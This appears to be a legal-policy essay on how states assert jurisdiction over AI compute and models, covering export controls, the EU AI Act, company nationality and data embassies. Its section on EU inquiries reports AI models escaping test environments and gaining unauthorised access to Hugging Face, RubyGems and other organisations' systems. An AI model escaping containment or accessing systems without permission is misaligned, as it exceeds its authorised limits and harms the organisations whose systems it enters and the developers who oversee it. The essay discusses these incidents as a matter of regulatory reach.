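Malaysia's permit rule singles out chips by their American origin, as Washington does, but its legal basis is far less controversial. Malaysia is regulating goods on its own territory, and its customs officers can stop them at the port. The rule's weakness is that it covers only the movement of chips. No one needs a permit when a Chinese company rents a chip in Johor, because the chip stays in its rack.

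A new law might close that gap. A few days before the American announcement, Johari said the government was considering one that would let it monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia could copy the American threshold and require a Malaysian licence for large Chinese customers. China might dislike such a law, but it could not seriously argue that Malaysia lacked the authority to make it. This helps explain the American threat against countries that tolerate evasion, which presses host states to use powers that the United States does not have.

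#### Inspections in Singapore

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using chips. Tham (2026) explains in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. The distinction matters legally, but may make little practical difference to a company under investigation.

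One such check had already taken place in June 2025, when officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American investigators suspected of helping Chinese customers evade the controls. Megaspeed has denied this. Singapore facilitated the visit, so the inspection did not break the rule against acting in another state's territory without permission. Singapore also benefits from having a record of its help, because American officials can hardly present the visit as proof that they needed no permission.

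Singapore has less computing at stake than its sales figures suggest. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were for use there. Most went directly from the factory to other countries. Wong thought the country could manage a fall in that trade and was more concerned about supplies for its own data centres.

#### Indonesia and Brazil

In Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026), Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, says the government will agree a common position, enforce its existing rules and ask Washington to clarify the licensing process. She also urged data centres to know who their customers are and what they are computing. Indonesian operators would need much the same information to comply with the American rule.

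In return, an American official, Jacob Helberg, said that "trusted partners" would keep their access to American technology and that the United States looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). By then, the server makers Dell and Supermicro had told customers in four of the five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) that Nvidia was not allowing their orders to be shipped. The rule does not require this, since exporters may apply for licences. A supplier worried about its own position in Washington can evidently restrict a country's access more than the law does.

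Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the licence requirement could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that the country is encouraging through its Redata programme. He adds that Washington can approve individual sales, so the measure is not a general embargo.

### Whether the control is "peaceful"

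Huber called a display of sovereignty peaceful if other states did not challenge it, and he was looking for protests from a rival for the same territory. China challenged the November rule within a day, which would defeat the American control on a simple reading that counts any state's protest. But China objects as the home state of the customers and does not claim to govern data centres in Johor or Jakarta. The host states' protests would matter most under his test, and those states have questioned parts of the policy while telling their companies to comply.

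Foreign governments' cooperation is not entirely free, since Washington has threatened trade restrictions against those that do too little. But economic pressure does not necessarily invalidate their consent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo and aid cuts against Nicaragua as a breach of the rule against intervention. A Malaysian government that complies to protect its data centre industry has probably still consented.

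It is much less clear what Malaysia and Singapore have consented to. Anwar accepted conditions for American companies but rejected wider ones. Wong offered to facilitate inspections but denied that Singapore enforces foreign export law. Neither recognised a general American right to govern chips based on their origin, and a tribunal should be slow to infer one from a few weeks of cautious statements. American control is tolerated in some places and disputed in others, so it is not peaceful in Huber's sense.

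Even if no host state objected, Malaysia would still be sovereign in Johor under the Palmas test, though every operator there might need American permission to take on a customer. The United States has influence because the operators need the next shipment of chips, and the test does not cover that kind of power.

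## The EU AI Act and models trained outside the Union

The European Union has less control over AI hardware than the United States. American companies design most of the chips, and most of the frontier models Europeans use are trained outside the Union. The EU therefore acts as a market state, on behalf of member countries that have given it power over their common market. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models in the Union. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task.

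### How a foreign model comes under the Act

The rules on models apply to a provider, normally the company that develops a model and supplies it under its own name. *Article 2*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers "placing on the market" a model in the Union, wherever their offices are. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time, in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A Californian company that trains a model in Texas comes under the Act when it offers the model to customers in Berlin.

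A developer's European nationality is not enough by itself to bring it under the Act's rules on models. If the French developer in the hypothetical case sold its model only in Brazil, those rules might not apply unless its staff used the model in Paris.

The Act also applies to some companies that sell nothing in Europe. Suppose an employer in Madrid sends job applications to a contractor in Buenos Aires, which ranks them with an AI system and returns the list. The Act covers the contractor because the employer uses the system's output in the Union. This rule applies only to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a ranking tool. The company that trained the model inside the system does not take on a model provider's duties merely because some of the model's output reaches Spain.

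A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the Union before it places a model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can then send its questions to an address in the Union. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office. The representative usually has no control over the weights or the chips, so it mainly receives letters and keeps documents.

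Some duties concern what the provider did during training. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble states that this duty applies wherever the training took place. A company that lawfully copied books in a country with looser rules may therefore have to meet a stricter standard to sell the model in the EU.

### The compute threshold

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

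The figures for chips in the American rule give an idea of how much this is. If a cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, a common rough assumption, it would reach the threshold in the following times:

| Cluster | Operations per second at 40% of full speed | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s, about the American limit for a Chinese customer | 3.0 × 10^17 | about 385 days |
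| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 2.3 × 10^18 | about 50 days |
| 16,000 H100s, the most Meta used for Llama 3.1 | 6.3 × 10^18 | about 18 days |

Unlike the American limit on a customer's computing power, the European threshold applies to all the computation that went into a model, so a developer with a small cluster can still exceed it by training for long enough. Under the Act, operations count wherever the developer performs them, so moving a training run from Norway to Texas does not reduce the total.

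FLOP are a rough measure of danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The Act partly allows for this. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, the Commission may change the threshold or apply the same classification to a smaller model because of its abilities or its reach in the European market. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is not dangerous.

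The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips long in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, and the Commission could hear about the model months before anyone in Europe can use it. But the Commission relies on the developer to report the figure, since it does not measure compute in the data centre itself.

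### What the Commission can and cannot do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets it request the weights, the source code, access to the infrastructure hosting the model, and everything else the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. Previously, the EU relied more on goodwill. For example, Anthropic offered the Union's cybersecurity agency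 access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the Union, or withdraw the model from the market. In urgent cases where there is initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

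None of these powers lets European officials enter a data centre in Texas. The provider must give them access to the system, probably over the internet, much as Microsoft would have retrieved the emails from Dublin. This may be difficult if the provider rents its chips, because the duty to give access falls on the provider, not the data centre's operator. In the hypothetical case, the French developer could hand over its weights but might have no right to let anyone into the Canadian firm's data centre.

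The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), mentions on-site inspections by the AI Office. These inspections concern AI systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed its underlying model. An inspection in Texas would still need American consent under the *Lotus* rule.

The Commission cannot stop a training run abroad. It can only bar the resulting model from sale in Europe and fine the company. It can collect the fine only if the company has money or business in the EU, because courts do not normally enforce another country's penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers, so this limit matters more for a developer that has neither.

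A staff shortage may be a more immediate constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first challenge was a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Google reported a similar incident in September.

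The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced on 14 October that the Office had begun to enforce the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests cover security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

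The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing them and might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies received" from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any EU-based organisation.

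#### The exemption for research and testing

It is doubtful whether the Act covers these incidents. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one that its developer has put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both comments, adding that the breach affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

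Scannell's position is more convincing for a model that its developer has never released. Supplying a model in the course of business is a deliberate act, and a model breaking into a server does not count as supply. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a law on escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act covers them.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data about it. OpenAI's test became a real-world event by accident, so this exception does not seem to help the Commission.

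The Commission has a stronger argument about models that do reach the market. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this reading, a company that sells a model in Europe is responsible for how it contained the model before selling it. The exemption also does not cover tests of a model that is already on sale. The result may therefore depend on which models took part in the Hugging Face breach. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role.

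The Commission has already applied the Act to one earlier test. According to Soares, the Commission believes OpenAI should have reported an incident in May in which the company's models escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. No court has ruled on this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

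### Effects in European competition law

The EU's right under international law to regulate foreign sellers is much better established, because its courts have upheld it in competition cases for decades. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from countries then outside the European Community, including Finland, Canada and the United States, challenged fines for fixing the prices they charged European customers. They argued that they had made any agreement abroad. The Court of Justice replied that what mattered was where they carried it out, which was in the Community, where they sold the pulp. Otherwise any cartel could escape European law by meeting in another country. (The Court cancelled most of the Commission's findings in 1993 because the evidence of price-fixing was too weak, but this did not affect the ruling on jurisdiction.)

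The producers in *Wood Pulp* had sold goods in Europe under their agreement, but the conduct in *Gencor* (1999) was more remote from Europe. Gencor, a South African company, wanted to merge its platinum business with that of Lonrho, a British company whose platinum mines were also in South Africa. The South African competition authorities did not object, but the Commission prohibited the merger. The Court of First Instance upheld the decision, holding that international law allows the EU to control a foreign merger if it will foreseeably have an "immediate and substantial effect" in the Community. The merger would have left two companies dominating the world platinum market, on which European buyers also depended.

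*Intel* (2017) concerned payments by the American chip maker to Lenovo, a Chinese computer company, to delay or cancel laptops with a competitor's chips. Intel argued that these dealings had little to do with Europe. The Court of Justice accepted both the *Wood Pulp* approach and the *Gencor* test as grounds for jurisdiction. Probable effects in Europe were enough, and the Court judged whether they were substantial by considering Intel's whole strategy against its competitor rather than each deal separately. It sent the case back for other reasons, and a lower court later annulled the €1.06 billion fine.

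An ordinary release of a frontier model easily meets these standards. The developer supplies the model to Europeans, as the pulp producers supplied pulp, so nobody has to estimate its effects. For an escaped agent, the Commission would have to rely on effects. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly call another escape unforeseeable, and an attack on a platform with European customers would affect those customers immediately. Whether the effect is substantial would depend on the damage. *Gencor* suggests that the EU does not have to wait for harm, since the Commission stopped that merger before it took place.

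But these cases define how far the EU *may* legislate, and they cannot extend a law that its legislators limited to products on the market. The EU treaties expressly prohibit agreements that have the effect of restricting competition in the common market, while the AI Act has no similar general clause about the effects of models.

A closer precedent for counting FLOP performed abroad comes from aviation. The EU required airlines to hold emission permits for whole flights to and from its airports, including the part over other countries and the high seas. The Court of Justice upheld this in 2011, reasoning that the EU may set conditions for using its airports even if some of the pollution occurs elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the EU can ask how a company trained a model before letting it sell the model in Europe. Despite this ruling, the EU suspended the permit rule for most long-distance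 flights after China, India, the United States and others objected.

### The limits of regulating through the market

A large practical advantage of regulating by market is that the EU does not need to find or control the chips. A developer can move its training from Norway to Texas or buy its hardware from another supplier and still have the same duties in Europe. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so if the Commission demands safer training, the developer will often find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. Filters and usage limits are much easier to vary by country, so European rules about these may have little effect elsewhere.

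All of this assumes that the developer wants to sell in Europe. In 2024 Meta did not license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that contained them. Under Commission guidelines of 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there takes on the provider's duties. That company may be a small software firm that knows little about how the developer trained the model.

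Withholding a model from the EU market protects Europeans from some risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot. It protects them much less from a model that can attack computers, because someone outside Europe can use the model against a hospital in Lyon. The Commission's strongest sanction, a ban on sales, would also have no effect on a developer that had already decided not to sell the model in the EU.

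Models that a company uses only internally may be the hardest to regulate this way. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers them. It is a memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research concedes in its summary of the memorandum in *All Governances Papers* that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, but offers four readings that could include them. One relies on the rule that a company can put an AI system into service for its own use in the Union. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an unreleased model in their work, the Act might apply even if no customer ever saw the model.

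The Act's preamble supports this reading up to a point. It treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. But it excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, while one that only runs experiments probably is not. In either case, a company could weaken the argument by letting only its staff in California use the model, although the location of staff is an odd basis for a safety rule.

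Developers can therefore avoid the Act most easily while a model is still secret, which may also be when it is most dangerous. The EU still has some influence over a company that sells other models in Europe, because it can fine the company for breaches involving those models. It has much less influence over a company that builds a powerful model for its own use and sells nothing in Europe.

The EU would fail the Palmas test for a data centre in Texas, since it performs no public functions there and claims no right to. It can still make the developer change how it trains a model if the developer wants to sell that model in Europe. Huber's conditions don't help decide whether that demand is lawful, because the EU's authority comes from its market and not from control over the place where the training happens.

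## Which country a company belongs to: Barcelona Traction and Manus

The EU loses most of its influence over a developer that stops selling in Europe. A home state does not have this problem, because it can regulate its own companies wherever they build and sell. But it has to know which companies are its own. A company may be incorporated in one country, have its head office in another and have its owners in a third.

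The best-known ruling on the subject is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The case concerned a Canadian company that had power stations in Spain and, according to Belgium, mostly Belgian owners.

### Power stations in Catalonia, shares in Toronto

Barcelona Traction was a holding company, founded in Toronto in 1911 to own other companies. By 1936 its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. Belgium said that Belgians had held most of the shares since soon after the First World War, and 88% by the time of the dispute, but Spain did not accept the evidence.

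Barcelona Traction stopped paying interest on its bonds during the Spanish Civil War, and Spain later refused it the foreign currency to resume payments on those issued in sterling. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the sterling bonds asked a court in the Catalan town of Reus to declare the company bankrupt. Three days later the court did so and ordered the seizure of its assets. The share certificates of its main subsidiaries were outside Spain, but the Spanish trustees obtained court decisions cancelling the old shares, issued new ones and auctioned them in 1952 to a newly formed Spanish company.

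Canada protested for several years and proposed arbitration, which Spain ignored. By 1955 Canada had more or less given up. Belgium then sued Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders, and in 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. The court never decided whether Spain had treated the company unlawfully, because in its view only Canada could complain of a wrong done to a Canadian company.

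### Why ownership did not count

The case was about diplomatic protection, which is a state's right to take up the claim of one of its nationals against another state. The International Court of Justice began from the ordinary company law of most countries, in which a company is separate from its shareholders, so they do not own the power stations. Shareholders may lose money when someone wrongs the company, but the rights at stake are the company's. The Court compared them to creditors, who also lose money when someone ruins their debtor but have no claim of their own against that person.

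The Court's practical reason was that shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. If Belgium could sue because Belgians held 88% of the shares, the Court saw no fair way to refuse a state whose nationals held 1%. Several governments might then bring claims over the same events, and one could reopen a dispute that another had settled. The Court also did not find the result unfair to investors. People who set up a company abroad usually do so for tax or other advantages, and they accept the risk that the foreign government will not bring a claim for them.

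The Court applied the traditional rule, which gives the right to protect a company to the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office, its official address. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, read the judgment as making incorporation alone enough. That is nearly right, since most countries require companies formed under their law to have a registered office there. But the Court also noted that Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada for over fifty years and had held board meetings there in many of those years, so it is hard to know how the Court would have treated a company with only an official address in Canada.

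The ruling is weaker authority for deciding a company's nationality by its place of incorporation than its fame suggests. Belgium and Spain both accepted that the company was Canadian, so the Court did not have to choose between the place of incorporation and the place the company was really run from. The Court also recognised that courts sometimes look behind a company to its owners, for example to stop fraud or the evasion of legal duties. In 2006 the International Law Commission kept incorporation as the general rule in its draft articles on diplomatic protection, with an exception for a company that is controlled by foreigners, does no substantial business where it was formed, and is both managed and financially controlled from one other state.

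Only one state should be able to claim compensation for an injury, since otherwise Spain might have to pay twice, but that is no reason to stop two states from regulating the same company. Canada could require Barcelona Traction to file accounts in Toronto while Spain set safety rules for its dams. The judgment therefore doesn't give a home state exclusive authority over its companies, and a government would be misusing it by citing it to keep Norway's inspectors out of a Canadian-run data centre.

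### Four tests and their answers

Governments use at least four tests to decide which country a company belongs to:

| Test | What it looks at | Barcelona Traction in 1948 | Manus under Meta in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The law under which the founders created the company | Canada | Singapore |
| Headquarters | The main office | Canada | Singapore |
| Place of management | Where the directors actually take the main decisions | Probably Canada | Singapore, or the United States if Meta took them |
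| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the chain of ownership | Belgium, on Belgium's account | United States |

A state can also combine the tests. US chip rules, for example, cover any company with its headquarters or its ultimate parent in China. Combining the tests makes evasion harder, but also makes two states more likely to claim the same company.

Judging a company's nationality by incorporation alone gives some odd results for AI. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has large computing clusters, would be Caymanian on that test because its top company is registered in the Cayman Islands. The United States did not treat it as Caymanian. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and in 2024 it passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance gave up control. A joint venture with majority American ownership took over in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with just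 under 20%.

Manus is stranger still, because none of the four tests points to China, and China nevertheless stopped its sale.

### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or writing code with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, developed the early version. According to Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots*, a legal analysis of the case, a sister company with a similar name was set up in Singapore around 2023. Manus came out in March 2025, and that summer the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and, by its own account, none in China.

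Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The companies never published the price, which the press estimated at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O'Melveny, reports that the deal closed in December 2025 and that Meta had integrated Manus by the time China acted, though some accounts call the acquisition "proposed".

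#### What China ordered

On 8 January 2026, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry commented on the investigation, saying that companies must obey Chinese law on overseas investment, technology exports and data transfers, as Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports. The ministry did not accuse Manus of breaking any of these laws.

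The order came on 27 April from a different body, the office for security reviews of foreign investment at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency. The office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. The public statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. It gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal of the order.

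The legal basis was China's system for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds, which took its present form in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the system covers direct and indirect investment in China and requires foreign buyers to notify the authorities before taking control of a business in fields such as key technologies. Control means more than half the shares, or enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. If the authorities prohibit a purchase that has already happened, they can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before it.

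It is less obvious how an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counts as investment in China, even indirectly. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the authorities looked at substance, since Chinese engineers had built the technology in China and moving the holding company did not change that. Chambers offers a similar explanation and relies partly on the order's use of the word "project", which might mean that the authorities were reviewing Manus as a continuing piece of technology and not just the shares of one company. But one word is weak evidence, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) uses the English phrase "the Manus acquisition project", which suggests that the project was simply the purchase.

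The two analyses differ more on export controls. Zhou believes the transfer of Manus's algorithms raised serious concerns under China's technology export rules. Chambers is more cautious because the relevant entry in China's export list covers AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Nobody has shown that Manus's software was designed that way.

#### How it ended

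In June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy Manus back for about $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta took over, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. Manus said it had to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

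Manus was independent again under its founders by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

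#### Whether China had a good claim

China had a territorial link to the early work, because the research took place in Beijing and any technology or data the Beijing company transferred to Singapore left from Chinese territory. China could have regulated such transfers at the time without deciding Manus's nationality. Its claim over the sale is weaker. By December 2025 the seller and the buyer were both outside China, and without published reasons it is unclear which Chinese assets, if any, Meta was acquiring. The American case against TikTok was easier to justify on territorial grounds, because the business, the data and about 170 million users were in the United States.

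China did not need a strong legal argument to put pressure on people who were in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The commerce ministry said it knew nothing about this. If the report is right, the executives were in roughly the same position as the French officer in the *Lotus* case, whom Turkey could arrest only because he had come ashore.

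Under the reasoning in *Barcelona Traction*, Singapore could bring a claim for harm the order caused to the Singaporean company, but the United States could not do so merely because Meta owned it. The Court also accepted that shareholders have some rights of their own, such as the right to vote and to receive dividends. An order forcing Meta to give up its shares would affect Meta's own property, so the United States could probably bring a claim about that, though it would still have to show that China had broken international law.

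Manus is also an imperfect guide to frontier computing. It was known for coordinating models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude. The order did not concern chips or a data centre. China was protecting software and a team of engineers, which can move abroad far more easily than a training cluster.

### Who runs the data centres

A home state can reach computing abroad only if its companies run it. In the survey by Richardson and colleagues, American companies operated 48%, by investment value, of the data centres outside the United States.

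The researchers looked for projects in 193 countries by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each one and manually checking the results. Where it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They assigned each company to the country where it has its headquarters, so ByteDance appears as Chinese.

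The researchers searched for "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies to build them, which probably favoured government-backed schemes over ordinary commercial data centres. The study relies on public reports, and some governments, China's in particular, say little about their computing. Land and labour costs also vary by country, so the same investment does not always buy the same computing power. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

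Two of the study's broader estimates need some care. It reports that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but this appears to include Chinese companies operating inside China. Without them the figure is about 49%. It also estimates that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity. This adds the 54% that stands on American soil to the American operators' share of the rest:

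0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The first number is an estimate of existing capacity, while the 0.48 is a share of money that includes planned buildings. The total is therefore useful only as a rough indication that American companies extend their government's reach a good deal.

A country may depend on foreigners for more than operators. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a 2025 Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that provides the computing and the nationality of the company that makes the chips. In the hypothetical Norwegian case, these are Norway, Canada and the United States. Norway could change the second by requiring a Norwegian operator, without moving any machines. The third would be much harder to change, because every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find details of the chips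 used American designs.

Domestic companies operated only 11% of the value in the data, though the true share could be higher because many operators are unknown. If only a company's home state regulated its data centres, many host governments would have little say over the computing on their own land.

### What a home state can usefully regulate

Regulating a company by its domicile does give the regulator a single office to deal with. If Canada wants records of large training runs, it can write to the operator's head office in Toronto, where the company already files accounts and pays taxes, and the same order can cover its data centres in Norway and ten other countries. Canada does not have to find each building or ask each host country for permission to send an inspector. The operator also knows in advance which government it answers to.

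A company can change its domicile much more easily than it can move a data centre. If the Canadian operator dislikes the reporting rule, it can form a company in Bermuda, transfer the Norwegian lease to it and keep the same engineers. Canada could respond by applying its rule to every subsidiary with a Canadian parent. The operator would then have to move the parent too, which is possible but harder, since it may have to pay tax on the move and win its shareholders' approval. Canada could discourage this by fixing a company's nationality on the day a training run begins, so that a later move would not end its duties for that run. Huber's critical date similarly stopped states from improving their position after a dispute had begun.

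China's approach to Manus is harder to evade, because a company cannot change where its engineers did their early work. But it is unclear how long such a link lasts. Manus had left China only months before the sale. If the same reasoning applied after twenty years, or to any company with Chinese founders, a buyer could never be sure which governments had a veto. The International Court of Justice wanted to avoid this kind of confusion when it refused to let the shareholders' states bring claims.

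A rule based on domicile also leaves out the host country. Canada had Barcelona Traction's registered office and account books, but Spain had the power stations, and a Spanish court could order their seizure. Norway has the same physical control over a data centre on its territory. Its residents also live with the demand for power and water and would be closest to any accident, while a government in Ottawa has much less reason to care about them. Domicile is therefore a poor basis for deciding who inspects the building, and is best suited to duties that a company can carry out from its head office, such as keeping records, checking customers and reporting large training runs.

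The Palmas test cannot determine which of these ways of deciding a company's nationality to use, because it determines only who has governed a place. China had performed no public functions in Singapore when it stopped the sale of Manus, and nobody doubted who governed Singapore.

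## Authority shared by agreement: data embassies, Gulf campuses and satellites

China and Meta clashed over Manus after the sale went through, when no rule established which governments had a say. States can avoid some disputes of this kind by settling that question in advance. Huber accepted that neighbours can fix a boundary by treaty, and a host state can similarly agree to limit its powers over a building on its land. Estonia and Luxembourg made such an agreement in 2017 for a room of servers. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would offer comparable terms to other countries, and the United States has negotiated conditions for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

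### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia runs many of its public services online. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted a safe place abroad for government data and essential registers, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). It might have used an ordinary embassy, which the host's officials cannot enter without permission under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. But it was unclear whether the Convention would also protect servers in a data centre. Laura Kask, an Estonian legal adviser, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to go to court to find out.

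The two governments therefore signed their own rules on 20 June 2017. The full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill for Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement. Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre, and no Luxembourg official, including a judge or a police officer, may enter it without the approval of Estonia's representative. The only exception is a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action, when Luxembourg may presume that Estonia agrees. Luxembourg's courts cannot order a search of the space or the seizure of the equipment. The data have the status of Estonian state archives, and Estonia may encrypt its communications as it likes.

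Luxembourg keeps more authority over Estonia's "data embassy" than the popular name implies. It remains the landlord, and its law governs whatever the agreement, international law and European law do not cover. Estonia's staff get no personal immunity, and either side can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice. According to the Luxembourg government's memorandum to parliament, the data centre is not legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The site remains Luxembourg's territory, as it would even if it were a real embassy. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, was therefore wrong about the territory when he told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

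The agreement also covers the possibility that Estonia has no working government. If the agreement ends and Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must guard the servers as carefully as its own archives and hand them over only to a legal representative of Estonia. An occupying army could not obtain the servers just by sending someone to collect them, but Luxembourg might have to decide which of two rival governments was the legal one.

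The rules on how Estonia uses the room are harder to enforce. Estonia may not use it for anything outside the agreed purpose, but Luxembourg cannot send an inspector to check, although the room's electricity use might give it a clue. If Luxembourg suspected that Estonia was training a hacking model there, it could complain, take the dispute to three arbitrators, or give notice and wait two years. Weak enforcement hardly matters for a backup of the population register, but it would matter a great deal for a frontier training cluster, where the main danger comes from what the occupant does with the machines.

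### Saudi Arabia's draft law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. Despite the title, the draft is about data centres and does not regulate AI models. It proposes three kinds of hub, each of which could be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a law firm's summary, compares them along these lines:

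| Hub | Who would run it | Whose law would apply | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | A bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia |
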